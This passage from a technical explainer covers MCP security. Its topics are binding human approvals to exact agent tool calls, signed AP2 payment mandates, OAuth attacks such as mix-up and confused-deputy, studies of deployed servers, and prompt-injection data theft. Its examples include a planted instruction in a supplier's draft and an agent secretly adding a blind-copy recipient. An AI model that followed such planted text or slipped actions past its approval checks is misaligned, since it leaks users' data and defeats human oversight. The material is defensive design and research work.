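    "to": "lawyer@firm.example",
    "subject": "Contract draft",
    "body": "Could you check clause 4 by Friday?"
  },
  "user": "employee-17",
  "approvalId": "ap-204",
  "expires": "2026-11-24T10:15:00Z"
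}
```

The record names the server because another server might also offer a tool called `send_email`. The approval then works as follows, assuming the company runs a gateway between its hosts and remote servers:

1. The host writes the record in a canonical form, which fixes details such as the order of the fields. Otherwise two programs could write the same content differently and get different hashes. RFC 8785 is a common standard for this.
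2. The host computes a hash of the record, *h* = SHA-256(record).
3. The host displays the fields of the record to the employee.
4. When she approves, her device signs *h* with a private key that the model can't reach.
5. The gateway receives the call, the approval number, the expiry time and the signature. It rebuilds the record from the call it is about to forward, computes the hash again, and checks the signature against the result using her public key.
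6. If the signature is valid, the time limit hasn't passed and nobody has used `ap-204` before, the gateway marks the number as used and forwards the call.

| What arrives at the gateway | Result |
|---|---|
| The call she approved, at 10:05 | The gateway forwards it |
| The same text to another address | The hash differs, so the signature is invalid |
| Other text to the lawyer | The hash differs, so the signature is invalid |
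| The approved call again, at 10:06 | `ap-204` has already been used |
| The approved call for the first time, at 10:30 | The approval has expired |

The gateway marks the number as used before it forwards the call. If the connection then fails, nobody may know whether the email went out, and the employee has to approve a new attempt. Forwarding the call before marking the number would risk sending the email twice.

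If one trusted program both shows the prompt and makes the call, it doesn't need a signature, because it can store the exact call and run that copy after approval. A signature helps when the approval passes through software that might alter it, or when someone else needs to verify it later.

These checks ensure that the mail server receives the call the employee approved, but the mail firm could still send something else. The company has to put the checks in its host or gateway, because MCP's `tools/call` message has no standard field for an approval.

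Even an honest server can produce a different effect from the same call. If the address is a mailing list and someone adds an outsider after the employee approves, the arguments and the hash stay the same. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this problem stale consent and argues that an approval should cover the effect. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that also ties approval to relevant facts about the current state. If a user approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval becomes invalid. For `delete_file`, the host could add a hash of the file's contents to the record, so approval to delete an old draft wouldn't cover a newer file at the same path. The file server would have to make the final comparison, because the file could change while the call is on its way.

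### What `requestState` does

A server that asks for approval itself, through elicitation, also has to match the approval to the action. When the file server asks whether to delete `/contracts/draft-3.docx`, it can use `requestState` to check that the "yes" it later receives is for that file.

The client holds this string while the employee decides. Under revision 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol, clients MUST return it unchanged and MUST NOT inspect it. Since a malicious client could ignore both rules, servers MUST reject a string that fails its integrity check. Servers may omit the check only if tampering could cause nothing worse than a failed request, which isn't true of a string that controls a deletion.

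In *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, Körbächer (2026) lists the choices the specification leaves to the server's developer, including the encoding, key management, size limit and policy on repeated use. He warns that base64, a common way of writing data as plain text, protects nothing. For example, the visible part of a `requestState` on MCP's tools page looks like random characters, but anyone can decode it to `{"location":"New York"}`. A client could edit such a string to say that the user had already confirmed a deletion, and a server that didn't check whether the string had been altered would carry out the deletion.

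MCP's official Python library does most of this work by default. According to Model Context Protocol, its standard server class encrypts the string and ties it to:

- a time limit, 10 minutes by default for each round of questions
- the logged-in user, if the library has checked the user's access token
- the tool and a hash of its arguments
- the exact wording of the question, if the developer uses the library's built-in way of asking.

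The library's low-level server class does none of this unless the developer turns it on. The standard class generates a new key each time it starts. If a company runs several copies of the server without a shared key, an answer may reach a copy that can't verify it. That copy rejects the answer, which is safe, but the user has to start again.

Even with all these checks, someone could use the same answer twice within the time limit. For example, if a colleague uploaded a new file to the old path a minute after the deletion, a repeated request would delete that file too. Model Context Protocol states explicitly that answers can be reused this way, and requires servers to enforce single use themselves where they need it. The file server therefore has to remember which approvals it has already used.

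`requestState` protects the server from a dishonest client, but a dishonest server can still mislead the employee because it writes both the question and the string. The mail firm could ask her whether to save a draft and treat her "yes" as permission to send it.

### Showing the real action

Binding an approval to a call helps only if the person saw that call. In many coding agents, the model writes the summary that the user approves. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, proposes a property called Consent Integrity, which has four conditions:

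- A trusted program outside the agent produces the display from the real action and ignores the agent's description.
- The display includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go or whether a deletion is permanent.
- The agent can't alter the prompt or answer it.
- No other action can run under the approval.

The second condition is fairly easy to meet for `send_email`, whose arguments are readable. It is much harder to meet for a coding agent that runs commands on a computer, because a short command can start a script that does almost anything. Weng's prototype decodes commands and reads the scripts they start. If it can't classify an action, it reports this to the user instead of treating the action as safe.

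The prototype ties each approval to a hash of the action, and it rejected all three actions that Weng swapped in after approval. This test shows that the code works as designed, but it isn't evidence about real attacks. The prototype also assumes, but doesn't enforce, that every action passes through the mediator and that the agent can't interfere with the prompt.

Weng learned more from testing how well the prototype explains commands. It flagged 90.0% of 1,330 documented ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, but in about two-thirds of those cases (792 of 1,197) the warning was only that the prototype couldn't inspect the action. It would also have prompted the user for 95.9% of 28,798 examples of normal commands, usually because it didn't recognize the program. Adding programs to its trusted list would reduce the prompts, but every harmful command it missed used a program already on that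 list.

The figure for normal commands probably overstates how often a typical developer would see a prompt, because the examples come from a catalogue of 6,503 tools in which rarely used programs count as much as everyday ones. Most MCP tools also have named arguments that a host can display directly. A tool such as `execute_sql` is an exception, since the user would have to understand the query.

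### A test of signed approvals

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up) that follows steps much like those in the email example. Because they don't trust the model, the software that runs it or the computer it runs on, the gateway runs on a separate machine and sends the approval card to the user's phone. The phone signs with a passkey, a private key normally used to log in to websites, and the gateway then runs its own stored copy of the call. If the agent sends different arguments after approval, the gateway refuses them.

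The gateway builds the card from the call and lists every recipient, including blind copies. The agent can add an explanation, which appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.

They compared ASU with weaker designs in three kinds of test:

| Test | Measure | Weaker design | ASU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted attempts to change, reuse or stretch an approval | Attacks that succeed | 100%, if the approval isn't tied to the call | 0% |
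| Harmful calls with a false description, shown to a simulated approver who compares the card with the task | Attacks that succeed | 54%, if the agent writes the card | 3% |
| Harmful calls shown to 15 language models acting as approvers | Attacks the models refuse | 30%, if they see only the agent's description | 98% |
| Harmless calls shown to the same models | Requests the models refuse | 0%, if they see only the agent's description | 16% |

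The design almost guarantees the result in the first row, because a changed call no longer matches the approved one. The second result depends on an approver who compares every detail, which people rarely do. When the simulated approver believed the agent's explanation, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with ASU too. Removing the explanation from the card reduced the success rate to 5%.

In one test case, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a blind copy to an outsider. All 15 language models approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, which left out the copy, but all of them refused it when they saw the gateway's card. The models also refused 16% of harmless calls, but in 88 of those 103 refusals they objected to placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real message bodies. Without those refusals, the rate would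 be about 2%.

Kodathala and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that ASU runs only approved calls and uses each approval once. The proof that a person approved each call depends on three assumptions: the person decides from the trusted card, only the user can register the first passkey, and the approval page shows the same action that the phone signs. When they removed any one assumption, Tamarin found an attack.

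The phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted prompt on the user's own computer. But none of the tests involved a compromised computer display, the main threat a separate phone would guard against. Limits on repeated requests helped, but an agent that kept asking still got a harmful call past a simulated human approver 45% to 60% of the time.

ASU also offers a narrower version of "always allow". If the employee ticked "allow similar" for the email to the lawyer, the assistant could send him different text for a limited time and number of messages, but it couldn't write to anyone else. But with a simulated approver who often approved without reading, this option raised the success rate of one attack from 30% to 70%, because a careless approval also covered later calls.

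### Signed payments

Payments raise the same problem, but several companies have to check the approval. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google released in 2025, uses signed records called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate, which authorizes the purchase, and a Payment Mandate, which authorizes the payment. A closed mandate covers one specific purchase, while an open mandate sets limits on purchases the agent may make later.

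Suppose the employee asks a shopping agent to buy a printer and stays to approve the order:

1. The merchant signs the checkout, which contains the printer and its price, and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent prepares both mandates, each tied to the merchant's checkout by a hash.
3. A Trusted Surface, a screen controlled by ordinary code with no language model, shows her the order. She approves it, and the agent receives the signed mandates.
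4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, the company that supplies the payment credentials, and in some cases to the payment network. They verify it, and the agent receives a credential for this payment.
5. The agent gives the merchant that credential and the Checkout Mandate. The merchant verifies the mandate and checks that its hash matches the checkout it issued.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the credential is valid for this checkout before taking the money.

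If the agent changed the printer or the price after she approved, the hash would no longer match. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which can carry AP2 mandates, also requires the Checkout Mandate to contain the merchant's signature, so the buyer's side signs the terms together with proof that the merchant offered them.

If she won't be there to approve the order, she signs open mandates in advance. They might allow one printer for up to €250 from either of two shops. They also contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. When the agent finds a suitable printer, it signs the closed mandates itself and sends them with the open ones.

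| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | This printer at this price | Limits on the purchase |
| Who signs the closed mandates | The user | The agent |
| What the merchant checks | The signature, and that the checkout is the one it issued | The same, and that the checkout meets every limit |
| What the credential provider and any network check | The signature on the payment | The signatures, and that the payment meets every limit |

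When the user is absent, her signature doesn't show that she wanted the particular printer. A €240 model that can't print on both sides would pass every check if she hadn't made two-sided printing a condition.

The signature also may not come from her own key. AP2 lets companies accept mandates from agent providers on a trusted list. A merchant then relies on the provider to have obtained her approval.

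Kodathala and colleagues tested the code that enforces these limits in version 0.2.0 of AP2's reference software, and it rejected every attempt to alter a payment. However, a total budget holds across several purchases only if the company using the software tracks what the agent has already spent. AP2 forbids agents from presenting another open mandate until they receive a rejection for the previous one. But it also treats agents as potential attackers, so the companies that check the mandates can't rely on agents to follow this rule.

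### What a signature can't show

A valid signature shows that someone's key signed particular data, but not what was on the screen at the time, because a passkey signs a string that the phone doesn't display. AP2 states that verified mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user saw. That is true only if the Trusted Surface displayed the order correctly, which the signature can't prove.

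A signature also can't show that the person who signed read the display or understood it. Weng claims only accurate presentation for Consent Integrity and leaves comprehension to future studies. Kodathala and colleagues didn't test people either, so their results can't show how often a real employee would notice a wrong address on the card.

Sometimes a person can't judge an action from the call alone. Suppose the employee has told the assistant not to send prices outside the company. The assistant copies the prices into a file called `summary.docx` and, an hour later, asks to email that file to the lawyer. Even an accurate prompt could give her no reason to refuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that the prompt repeat her original restriction word for word and explain how earlier steps bear on the action. Here, the prompt would show her that the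 attachment contains prices from the restricted file and link to the step where the assistant copied them.

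## What does OAuth authorization in MCP guarantee?

An approval lets one action go ahead, while an access token lets a client call a server on the employee's behalf until the token expires, however many calls the model makes. MCP's authorization rules, which come from OAuth 2.1, aim to ensure that a token works at only one server, for only the permissions it names, and only after someone with the right to grant them has agreed. Most of the rules protect honest parties from outsiders, and they do much less to protect against a server that the user has already authorized.

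### The four roles

OAuth exists so that a person can let one program use her account at another without giving it her password. She logs in at a service that both sides rely on, and that service gives the program a token with limited permissions. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of revision 2026-07-28, fits the parties of MCP into OAuth's roles:

| OAuth's name | In the running example | What it does |
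|---|---|---|
| Resource owner | The employee | Agrees to the access |
| Client | The assistant's client for the file server | Obtains the token and sends it with each request |
| Resource server | The file server | Checks the token, then carries out or refuses the request |
| Authorization server | The company's sign-on system | Identifies the employee, asks for her consent and issues the token |

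Strictly speaking, the company owns the files, and the employee can pass on only the access that she has herself.

Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, attributes many reasoning errors to confusion between the last two roles. The sign-on system records what the employee has granted, while the file server decides whether that grant is enough for a particular call. If the file server skips its own checks, even a carefully issued token does not protect the files.

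The assistant runs on the employee's computer, where other software might read its files, so it can't safely store a long-term secret to prove its identity. In OAuth, such a program is called a public client, and several of MCP's checks are meant to make up for the missing secret.

### One connection, from refusal to call

Suppose the assistant has never used the file server before. Its client sends a request without a token, and the file server refuses it:

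```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="https://files.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
                         scope="files:read"
```

The connection then goes as follows:

1. The client fetches the document at the `resource_metadata` address. It lists the authorization servers whose tokens the file server accepts, here only `login.example`.
2. The client fetches the metadata of `login.example`, which gives the addresses for logging in and for obtaining tokens. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026), the issuer's name in this document MUST match the address where the client looked for it, so a document at `attacker.example` can't pass itself off as the company's.
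3. The client picks a random secret for this one login.
4. The client opens the login page in the employee's browser. The request contains the client's ID, the scope `files:read`, the file server's address in a field called `resource`, and a hash of the secret.
5. The employee logs in and agrees that the assistant may read files.
6. The sign-on system sends her browser to an address on her own computer where the client is listening. The address carries an authorization code, which the client can exchange once for a token, and usually an `iss` field naming the issuer.
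7. The client checks `iss`. It then sends the code, the secret and the `resource` field to the sign-on system and receives an access token.
8. The client repeats its first request with the token attached, and the file server checks the token and answers.

Access tokens often take the form of a signed record, though MCP doesn't require this. The contents might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
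  "sub": "employee-17",
  "aud": "https://files.example/mcp",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "exp": 1795515300
}
```

The token's fields give the issuer, the user, the audience (the server that may accept the token), the scope and the expiry time. The model takes no part in these steps, and the host has no reason to show it the token.

### How a client identifies itself

An authorization server must identify the client program requesting access so that it can name the program on the consent page and send the authorization code to the right address. Developers traditionally registered their program with each authorization server in advance. That doesn't scale to MCP, where any host may connect to any server. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) tells clients to use an existing registration if they have one, and otherwise a Client ID Metadata Document.

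With this second method, the client's ID is a web address at which its developer publishes a short description:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Office Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://localhost:3000/callback"]
}
```

The authorization server fetches the document. It MUST check that the `client_id` inside matches the document's address exactly, and that the return address in the login request is on the list. An impostor can't add his own address without control of `assistant.example`. The company can also configure its sign-on system to accept only clients from approved domains.

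The older method, Dynamic Client Registration, lets a client send its details to an open address and get a new ID back. Revision 2026-07-28 deprecates it but keeps it for authorization servers that can't read metadata documents. Model Context Protocol now guarantees at least twelve months between a feature's deprecation and its removal, so the specification allows servers to keep offering Dynamic Client Registration until at least late July 2027.

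A metadata document proves who controls a domain, but it can't show which program on the employee's computer is listening for the authorization code. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that malicious software on her computer could give the assistant's ID, listen on a local port, and receive the code after she approves a page that names the assistant. Authorization servers MUST display the host name of the return address and SHOULD warn when it is only `localhost`. But the real assistant also uses `localhost`, so the employee would see the same warning either way.

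### Stolen codes

The authorization code passes through the browser, where another program might intercept it. MCP clients therefore have to use PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which is the purpose of the random secret in step 3. If the secret is *v*, the client sends this value with the login request:

*c* = BASE64URL(SHA-256(*v*))

The client reveals *v* only in step 7, when it redeems the code. The authorization server hashes *v* and issues the token only if the result equals *c*. A thief who has seen both the code and *c* still can't redeem the code, because computing *v* from *c* is infeasible.

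OAuth also has a "plain" method in which *c* is *v*, so anyone who sees the login request learns the secret. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires clients to use the hashed method if they technically can, and to refuse to continue if the authorization server's metadata doesn't list support for PKCE. But a server could list support without enforcing it, and still issue tokens to clients that leave PKCE out.

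PKCE protects only logins that the honest client starts. An attacker who starts a login himself chooses *v* and can redeem the code normally.

### Mix-up attacks

A mix-up attack works on a client that deals with several authorization servers, one of which an attacker controls, as Duende Software (2026) explains. An MCP host can easily be in this position, because it connects to servers from different organizations and each chooses its own authorization server. Suppose the mail firm runs a dishonest one at `auth.mail.example`:

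1. The employee adds the mail server to her assistant, and the client opens `auth.mail.example` in her browser.
2. That site immediately redirects her to `login.example` with a request, in the assistant's name, for access to the company's files. It copies the client's PKCE value into the request.
3. She sees her company's usual login page and approves.
4. `login.example` returns a code to the assistant. The client assumes that the code came from `auth.mail.example`, so it sends the code there along with the PKCE secret.
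5. The mail firm redeems the code at `login.example` and receives a token for the company's files.

PKCE fails because the client itself gives the secret to the attacker. The `resource` field doesn't help either, because the mail firm wrote the request that reached `login.example` and could name the file server in it.

The `iss` field stops the attack at step 4. The client recorded `auth.mail.example` as the expected issuer before it opened the browser, but the response names `login.example`, so the client MUST reject it before sending the code anywhere. The rule in revision 2026-07-28 covers four cases:

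| Does the expected server's metadata promise an `iss` field? | Is the field in the response? | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Rejects the response |
| No | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Continues |

In a mix-up attack, the server the client expects to hear from belongs to the attacker, who can write anything in its metadata. The third row therefore matters because the client compares the names even when the metadata doesn't mention the field.

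The protection in the fourth row fails if the company's sign-on system doesn't send `iss`, because the client then has nothing to compare and the attack succeeds. Under the current revision, authorization servers SHOULD send `iss` but are not required to. MCP's maintainers expect to change this to a MUST, but the draft still had SHOULD in late October 2026.

### Tokens at the wrong server

Suppose staff also log in to the mail server with their work accounts, so the company's sign-on system issues tokens for both servers. The mail firm receives a genuine token with every call. If the file server checked only the token's signature and expiry, the mail firm could send that token to the file server and read the company's files as the employee.

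Two rules prevent this. The client MUST name the intended server in the `resource` field, both when it opens the login page and when it exchanges the code for a token, so that the sign-on system can write that server into the token's audience. Every server MUST reject tokens issued for a different audience. The file server would therefore reject a token with `https://mail.example/mcp` in its `aud` field.

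The company's own file server makes the decisive check, so the mail firm's cooperation isn't needed for this. However, the company needs a sign-on system that acts on the `resource` field. Clients MUST send the field even to authorization servers that ignore it, and a token from such a server may have no specific audience. The file server then has to verify in some other way that the token was meant for it, or reject the token.

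Clients have had to send `resource` since revision 2025-06-18, but WorkOS (2026) writes that implementers still widely omit both the field and the audience check. WorkOS sells login services, so it has an interest in the problem, but Dissanayaka, an architect at another identity company, also calls this the most common exploit in production.

An audience check doesn't stop a thief from using a token stolen from the employee's computer or from a log, because the thief can present it to the server it was issued for. MCP's maintainers therefore recommend short-lived access tokens. A client may also hold a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens without another login. For public clients, authorization servers MUST replace the refresh token each time they issue a new access token, which limits how long a stolen refresh token is useful.

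### Confused deputies

Suppose the file server is a proxy for an outside storage firm that holds the documents. Under MCP, the file server MUST NOT forward the employee's token to that firm, a practice called token passthrough. It has to act as an OAuth client itself and get a separate token from the firm's authorization server. With passthrough, the firm would have to accept a token meant for another server, and its logs might attribute the request to the wrong program. Anyone with a stolen token could also use the file server as a relay.

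That second login creates the opening for the confused deputy attack on proxy servers. The attack requires four conditions: the file server uses one fixed client ID with the storage firm, it lets new clients register dynamically, the storage firm's login page remembers consent in a browser cookie, and the file server doesn't ask for consent to each new client. It then works like this:

1. The employee connects her assistant in the normal way. The storage firm sets a cookie recording that she has approved the file server's client ID.
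2. An attacker registers his own client with the file server, with a return address at `attacker.example`.
3. He sends the employee a link that starts a login for this client.
4. Her browser sends the cookie, and the storage firm skips its consent page.
5. The storage firm returns its code to the file server, which issues a code of its own and sends it to `attacker.example`.
6. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and uses the file server as the employee.

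PKCE doesn't stop this attack because the attacker started the login. The audience check doesn't stop it either, since the token was issued for the file server. The employee never agreed to the attacker's client, so before sending her to the storage firm, the file server MUST show its own consent page that names the client, the permissions and the address that will receive the code. It also has to record her consent separately for each client.

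Model Context Protocol notes that the attack still applies to proxies that keep dynamic registration. A proxy that accepts metadata documents from any domain seems to need the same page, because an attacker can publish one too.

### When a token is too narrow

Now the employee asks the assistant to clear out old drafts, and the model calls `delete_file`. Her token covers only `files:read`, so the file server leaves the file alone and answers:

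```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="files:delete",
                         resource_metadata="https://files.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

The model cannot add a scope to the token by writing text, so this refusal holds for every model as long as the server's check works. The client SHOULD then try to get a token with more scopes, which is called step-up authorization. It requests `files:read` and `files:delete` together, the employee returns to the login page, and the client repeats the call with the new token. The client should give up after a few failed attempts.

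Step-up can act as a warning. If the employee had only asked for a summary of the supplier's draft, a request for permission to delete files might make her suspicious. But the authorization server decides whether to ask her. A company could configure it to grant `files:delete` automatically to staff who are allowed to delete files, and then she would not see a request.

If she does agree, she agrees to more than one deletion. Assuming that her own account may delete both files and that the host adds no checks, the results are:

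| Call | Token for `files:read` | Token for `files:read` and `files:delete` |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file` on any document | Runs | Runs |
| `delete_file` on the old draft | Refused | Runs |
| `delete_file` on the signed contract | Refused | Runs |

An access token is not tied to a particular action, unlike a closed mandate in AP2, which covers one purchase. If the company wants someone to review each deletion, it still needs an approval step in the host.

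Permissions also tend to accumulate. Clients SHOULD combine newly required scopes with those they requested before, to keep access they still need. After a day of varied work, the assistant may hold every permission it needed at any point that day. Shorter-lived grants would limit this, but users would see more login pages.

The first request can also be too broad. If the file server's 401 response doesn't specify a scope, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. The maintainers intend that list to contain only the scopes needed for basic use. A developer who lists every scope, or defines a catch-all scope such as `files:*`, gives each assistant a token with broad access from the start.

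A scope limits what the program can do and adds nothing to the user's own rights. If the employee isn't allowed to delete a colleague's files, a token with `files:delete` shouldn't let the program delete them for her. The file server has to check her rights separately, and Model Context Protocol lists relying on the token's scopes alone as a common mistake.

### Scopes and tool labels

The server's developer defines the scopes and decides which tools require them. No rule in revision 2026-07-28 connects these decisions to the tools' annotations. The file server could label `delete_file` destructive and still run it for a token that covers only `files:read`. Its developer could also label the tool read-only by mistake while correctly requiring `files:delete`. Tool definitions have no standard field for the required scope, so a host can't compare it with the annotations.

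The scope has a stronger effect than the label because the server checks the scope when a call arrives, while the label only informs the host. A company that runs its own server can use an automated test to keep scopes and labels consistent. For each tool not labelled read-only, the test would send a call with a `files:read` token and confirm that the server refuses it.

Scopes protect a server and its users from clients that ask for too much. Even well-chosen scopes give the company little reassurance about the mail firm's server, because its operator writes the code that checks them and can ignore them.

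### When the company gives the consent

An employee who uses twenty servers may have to go through twenty logins, and the company has little control over which servers she accepts. An extension to MCP, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, moves that decision to the company's sign-on system. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) calls the approach Cross App Access and describes it as shifting authorization from the individual to the organization. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) dates the extension's release to 18 June 2026.

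The extension uses a type of credential called an ID-JAG, a signed statement in which the company's sign-on system vouches for a user to another authorization server. In outline:

1. The employee logs in to the assistant with her work account, as she would at the start of any day.
2. The assistant asks the sign-on system for an ID-JAG for the mail server. The sign-on system checks whether company policy allows this employee and this application to use it.
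3. If so, the assistant presents the ID-JAG to the mail firm's authorization server, which verifies the signature and issues an ordinary access token.
4. The assistant calls the mail server with that token.

The employee sees no separate consent page for the mail server. She can't connect an unapproved server through this route by mistake, and an administrator can withdraw access for everyone in one place. But she loses the chance to notice an unexpected connection, and the grant reflects a policy that someone wrote before she gave the assistant any task.

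All Model Context Protocol authorization extensions are optional and may have their own version numbers, so software that supports revision 2026-07-28 may not support this extension. The assistant, the sign-on system and the mail firm's authorization server all have to implement it.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, sees little in MCP's authorization that is new to companies already running OAuth. He treats the latest changes as established practice applied to more relationships and longer tasks. This familiarity helps security because administrators can use systems and staff they already have. However, those systems were built to check whether an application may have access, not whether a model's latest request makes sense.

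### Attacks through the login itself

The client finds where to log in by following addresses supplied by a server it may have no reason to trust. A malicious server can exploit this before anyone has logged in.

If the host runs in a company's data centre, the server could give it a metadata address that points to an internal system, such as the service that gives cloud machines their credentials. The host would make the request from inside the company's network, and an error message might reveal part of the response to the attacker. Model Context Protocol advises clients to block private network addresses and to apply the same check to redirects.

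A malicious server can also put a command in the login address. Some programs open a web page by passing its address to the operating system's command shell, which may run part of the address as a command. CVE-2025-6514 was a vulnerability of this kind in mcp-remote, a program that lets hosts built for local servers connect to remote ones. If a user connected a vulnerable version to a malicious server, the attacker could run commands on the user's computer without the model calling a tool or the user approving anything on a consent page.

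The developers of mcp-remote fixed the flaw in a later version. MCP's guidance now requires clients to reject login addresses that aren't ordinary web addresses and forbids opening any login address through a shell. The flaw was in how mcp-remote handled an address, not in OAuth, but it shows that a login process adds code that an untrusted server can attack.

### What deployed servers do

Authorization is OPTIONAL in MCP. Remote servers that support it SHOULD follow the rules described here. Local servers that communicate over standard input and output SHOULD NOT follow them, and instead take credentials from their environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. For example, a freelancer's local file server might start with a key that gives full access to her customer's store. That server would have no consent page, audience or step-up, and only the service behind it could restrict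 what the key allows.

Many remote servers have no authorization either. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find candidates and confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers:

| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
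| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Some servers don't need a login, such as one that looks up public train times. Zhou and colleagues checked a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was an internal customer database that anyone could query, with more than 5,000 records including names, phone numbers and home or office addresses.

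Of the 414 servers Padilla audited in July 2026, 380 (91.8%) didn't use OAuth, compared with about 70% in the larger study. Part of the difference may be because outsiders can audit an open server more easily than one behind a login. Some servers without OAuth require an API key, so the 380 were not necessarily all open to everyone. Padilla also found 687 tools that could run shell commands and had no access controls, which is a much clearer danger than a missing login on a server that only provides public information.

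To see how well servers implement OAuth, Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them. They started with the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised dynamic registration, because a tester can register with those automatically, and then removed duplicates, broken servers and others they couldn't test. Each of the 119 had at least one flaw:

| Flaw | Servers affected, of 119 |
|---|---|
| Lets a new client register any return address | 114 |
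| Accepts logins without PKCE, or with the plain method | 81 |
| Doesn't show the return address on the consent page | 72 |
| Accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| Accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| Requires PKCE from the MCP client but omits it when logging in to the service behind the server | 12 |
| Trusts a return address that an attacker can alter during that second login | 7 |
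| Lets a client use the same code twice | 6 |
| Omits, or makes predictable, the value that ties a response to its request | 3 |

The test covered only servers that used the registration method MCP has since deprecated, so the results don't describe all MCP servers. It excluded other servers, including 316 behind strict company access controls, which may well be more secure than the rest.

The most common flaw, accepting unfamiliar return addresses, is less serious than it sounds. Dynamic registration is designed to let unknown clients register themselves, so a server that accepts such an address is largely working as intended. To exploit the flaw, an attacker still has to send someone a link and get her to approve the request. This makes the 72 consent pages that hide the return address a serious problem, since that address is the detail most likely to reveal the attack.

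Zhou and colleagues describe one server that allowed an attacker to change the return address and leave out PKCE. An attacker could build a login link, wait for a user to approve it, and take over her account on a document-editing service. They present the missing PKCE as part of what made the attack work. Checking the return address would have prevented the attack, but requiring PKCE would not, because the attacker builds the link himself and could have included a PKCE value whose secret he knew.

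Of the 119 servers, 81 also log in to another company's service on the user's behalf, which could make them confused deputies. None of the nine flaw types covers token passthrough or a missing audience check, so the study can't show how many servers would accept a token meant for another server. MCP depends on the audience check to keep one server's credentials from working at another.

### What a valid token can't show

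A valid token on a `delete_file` call identifies the user and shows that someone granted the client permission to delete. Neither the token nor the rest of the message shows whether the user or a planted instruction prompted the call. Dissanayaka points out that OAuth records consent once, when the user grants access, but the agent may then make hundreds of calls and act in ways the user never expected. A refresh token lets the client continue after the user has left their desk.

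*MCP's Auth Hardening*, from the network security company Tigera, lists four things that the July changes leave to implementers: agent identity, authorization for each request, delegation and audit. Authorization for each request is the most directly relevant to the deletion, and a company can add it with a policy engine or an approval step.

OAuth also can't stop a dishonest server from misusing access it legitimately holds. Suppose the employee lets the mail server read her address book at another provider so it can complete recipients' names. The mail firm now has its own token for the address book. It could copy every contact without a call from the assistant, and the provider would see a valid token with the right audience and scope. Narrow scopes reduce what the firm can take, and withdrawing the grant stops further copying but doesn't recover what it has already copied.

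Correct tokens also don't prevent a leak between two honest servers. If the assistant reads a signed contract through one server and then emails it through another, each server receives a valid token with a sufficient scope.

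## Can labels on data prevent leaks that no single tool causes?

If the assistant follows the instruction planted in the supplier's draft, the company's files leak even though `read_file` and `send_email` both work correctly. The leak is possible only because one session has both tools. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three capabilities that let an attacker steal data when an agent has all of them:

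- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the stolen data out.

In the running example, two tools provide all three capabilities. `read_file` provides the first two, because the store holds both signed contracts and drafts from outsiders, and `send_email` provides the third. Removing any one capability would prevent the theft, but the employee needs all three to send a contract to the lawyer.

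Willison criticizes MCP for encouraging users to mix tools from different sources, because no vendor can secure a combination that the user assembles. The third capability, sending data out, is easy to overlook. An image that a tool loads or a link that the user clicks can carry stolen text in its web address.

Model Context Protocol concludes that the risk comes from the whole session, not from any single server. A host could treat a session as tainted once it has run a tool that reads untrusted content, and then require approval for anything that can send data out. The existing hints are a poor basis for this rule because none of them marks private data, and `openWorldHint` doesn't distinguish reading strangers' text from sending data to them (Dumbris, 2026, *MCP Tool Annotations*). Even with better hints, `read_file` would have the same label whether it opened a canteen menu or a signed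 contract, so distinguishing the two requires labels on the data itself.

### SEP-1913

Sam Morrow and Robert Reichel, who lead the Tool Annotations Interest Group, have proposed such labels in SEP-1913, Trust and Sensitivity Annotations. According to gyorgy's *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, the new fields include `sensitiveHint` (low, medium or high), `privateHint`, `maliciousActivityHint` and `attribution`. Servers would use them to mark the data a tool returns, so two calls to `read_file` could return different labels.

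The host would then carry the labels through the session. Dumbris summarizes the rules as follows:

- Sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall.
- A true-or-false label is true for combined data if it is true for any part.
- Attribution accumulates, so combined data keeps the attributions of all its parts.

If the assistant reads a menu marked low and then a contract marked high and private, the session becomes high and private. If the host has a rule against sending private data to open-world tools (gyorgy's example), it would then block the next `send_email` call.

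A host that relied only on three levels of sensitivity would have to treat the lawyer and the supplier alike, even though only the lawyer may read the contract.

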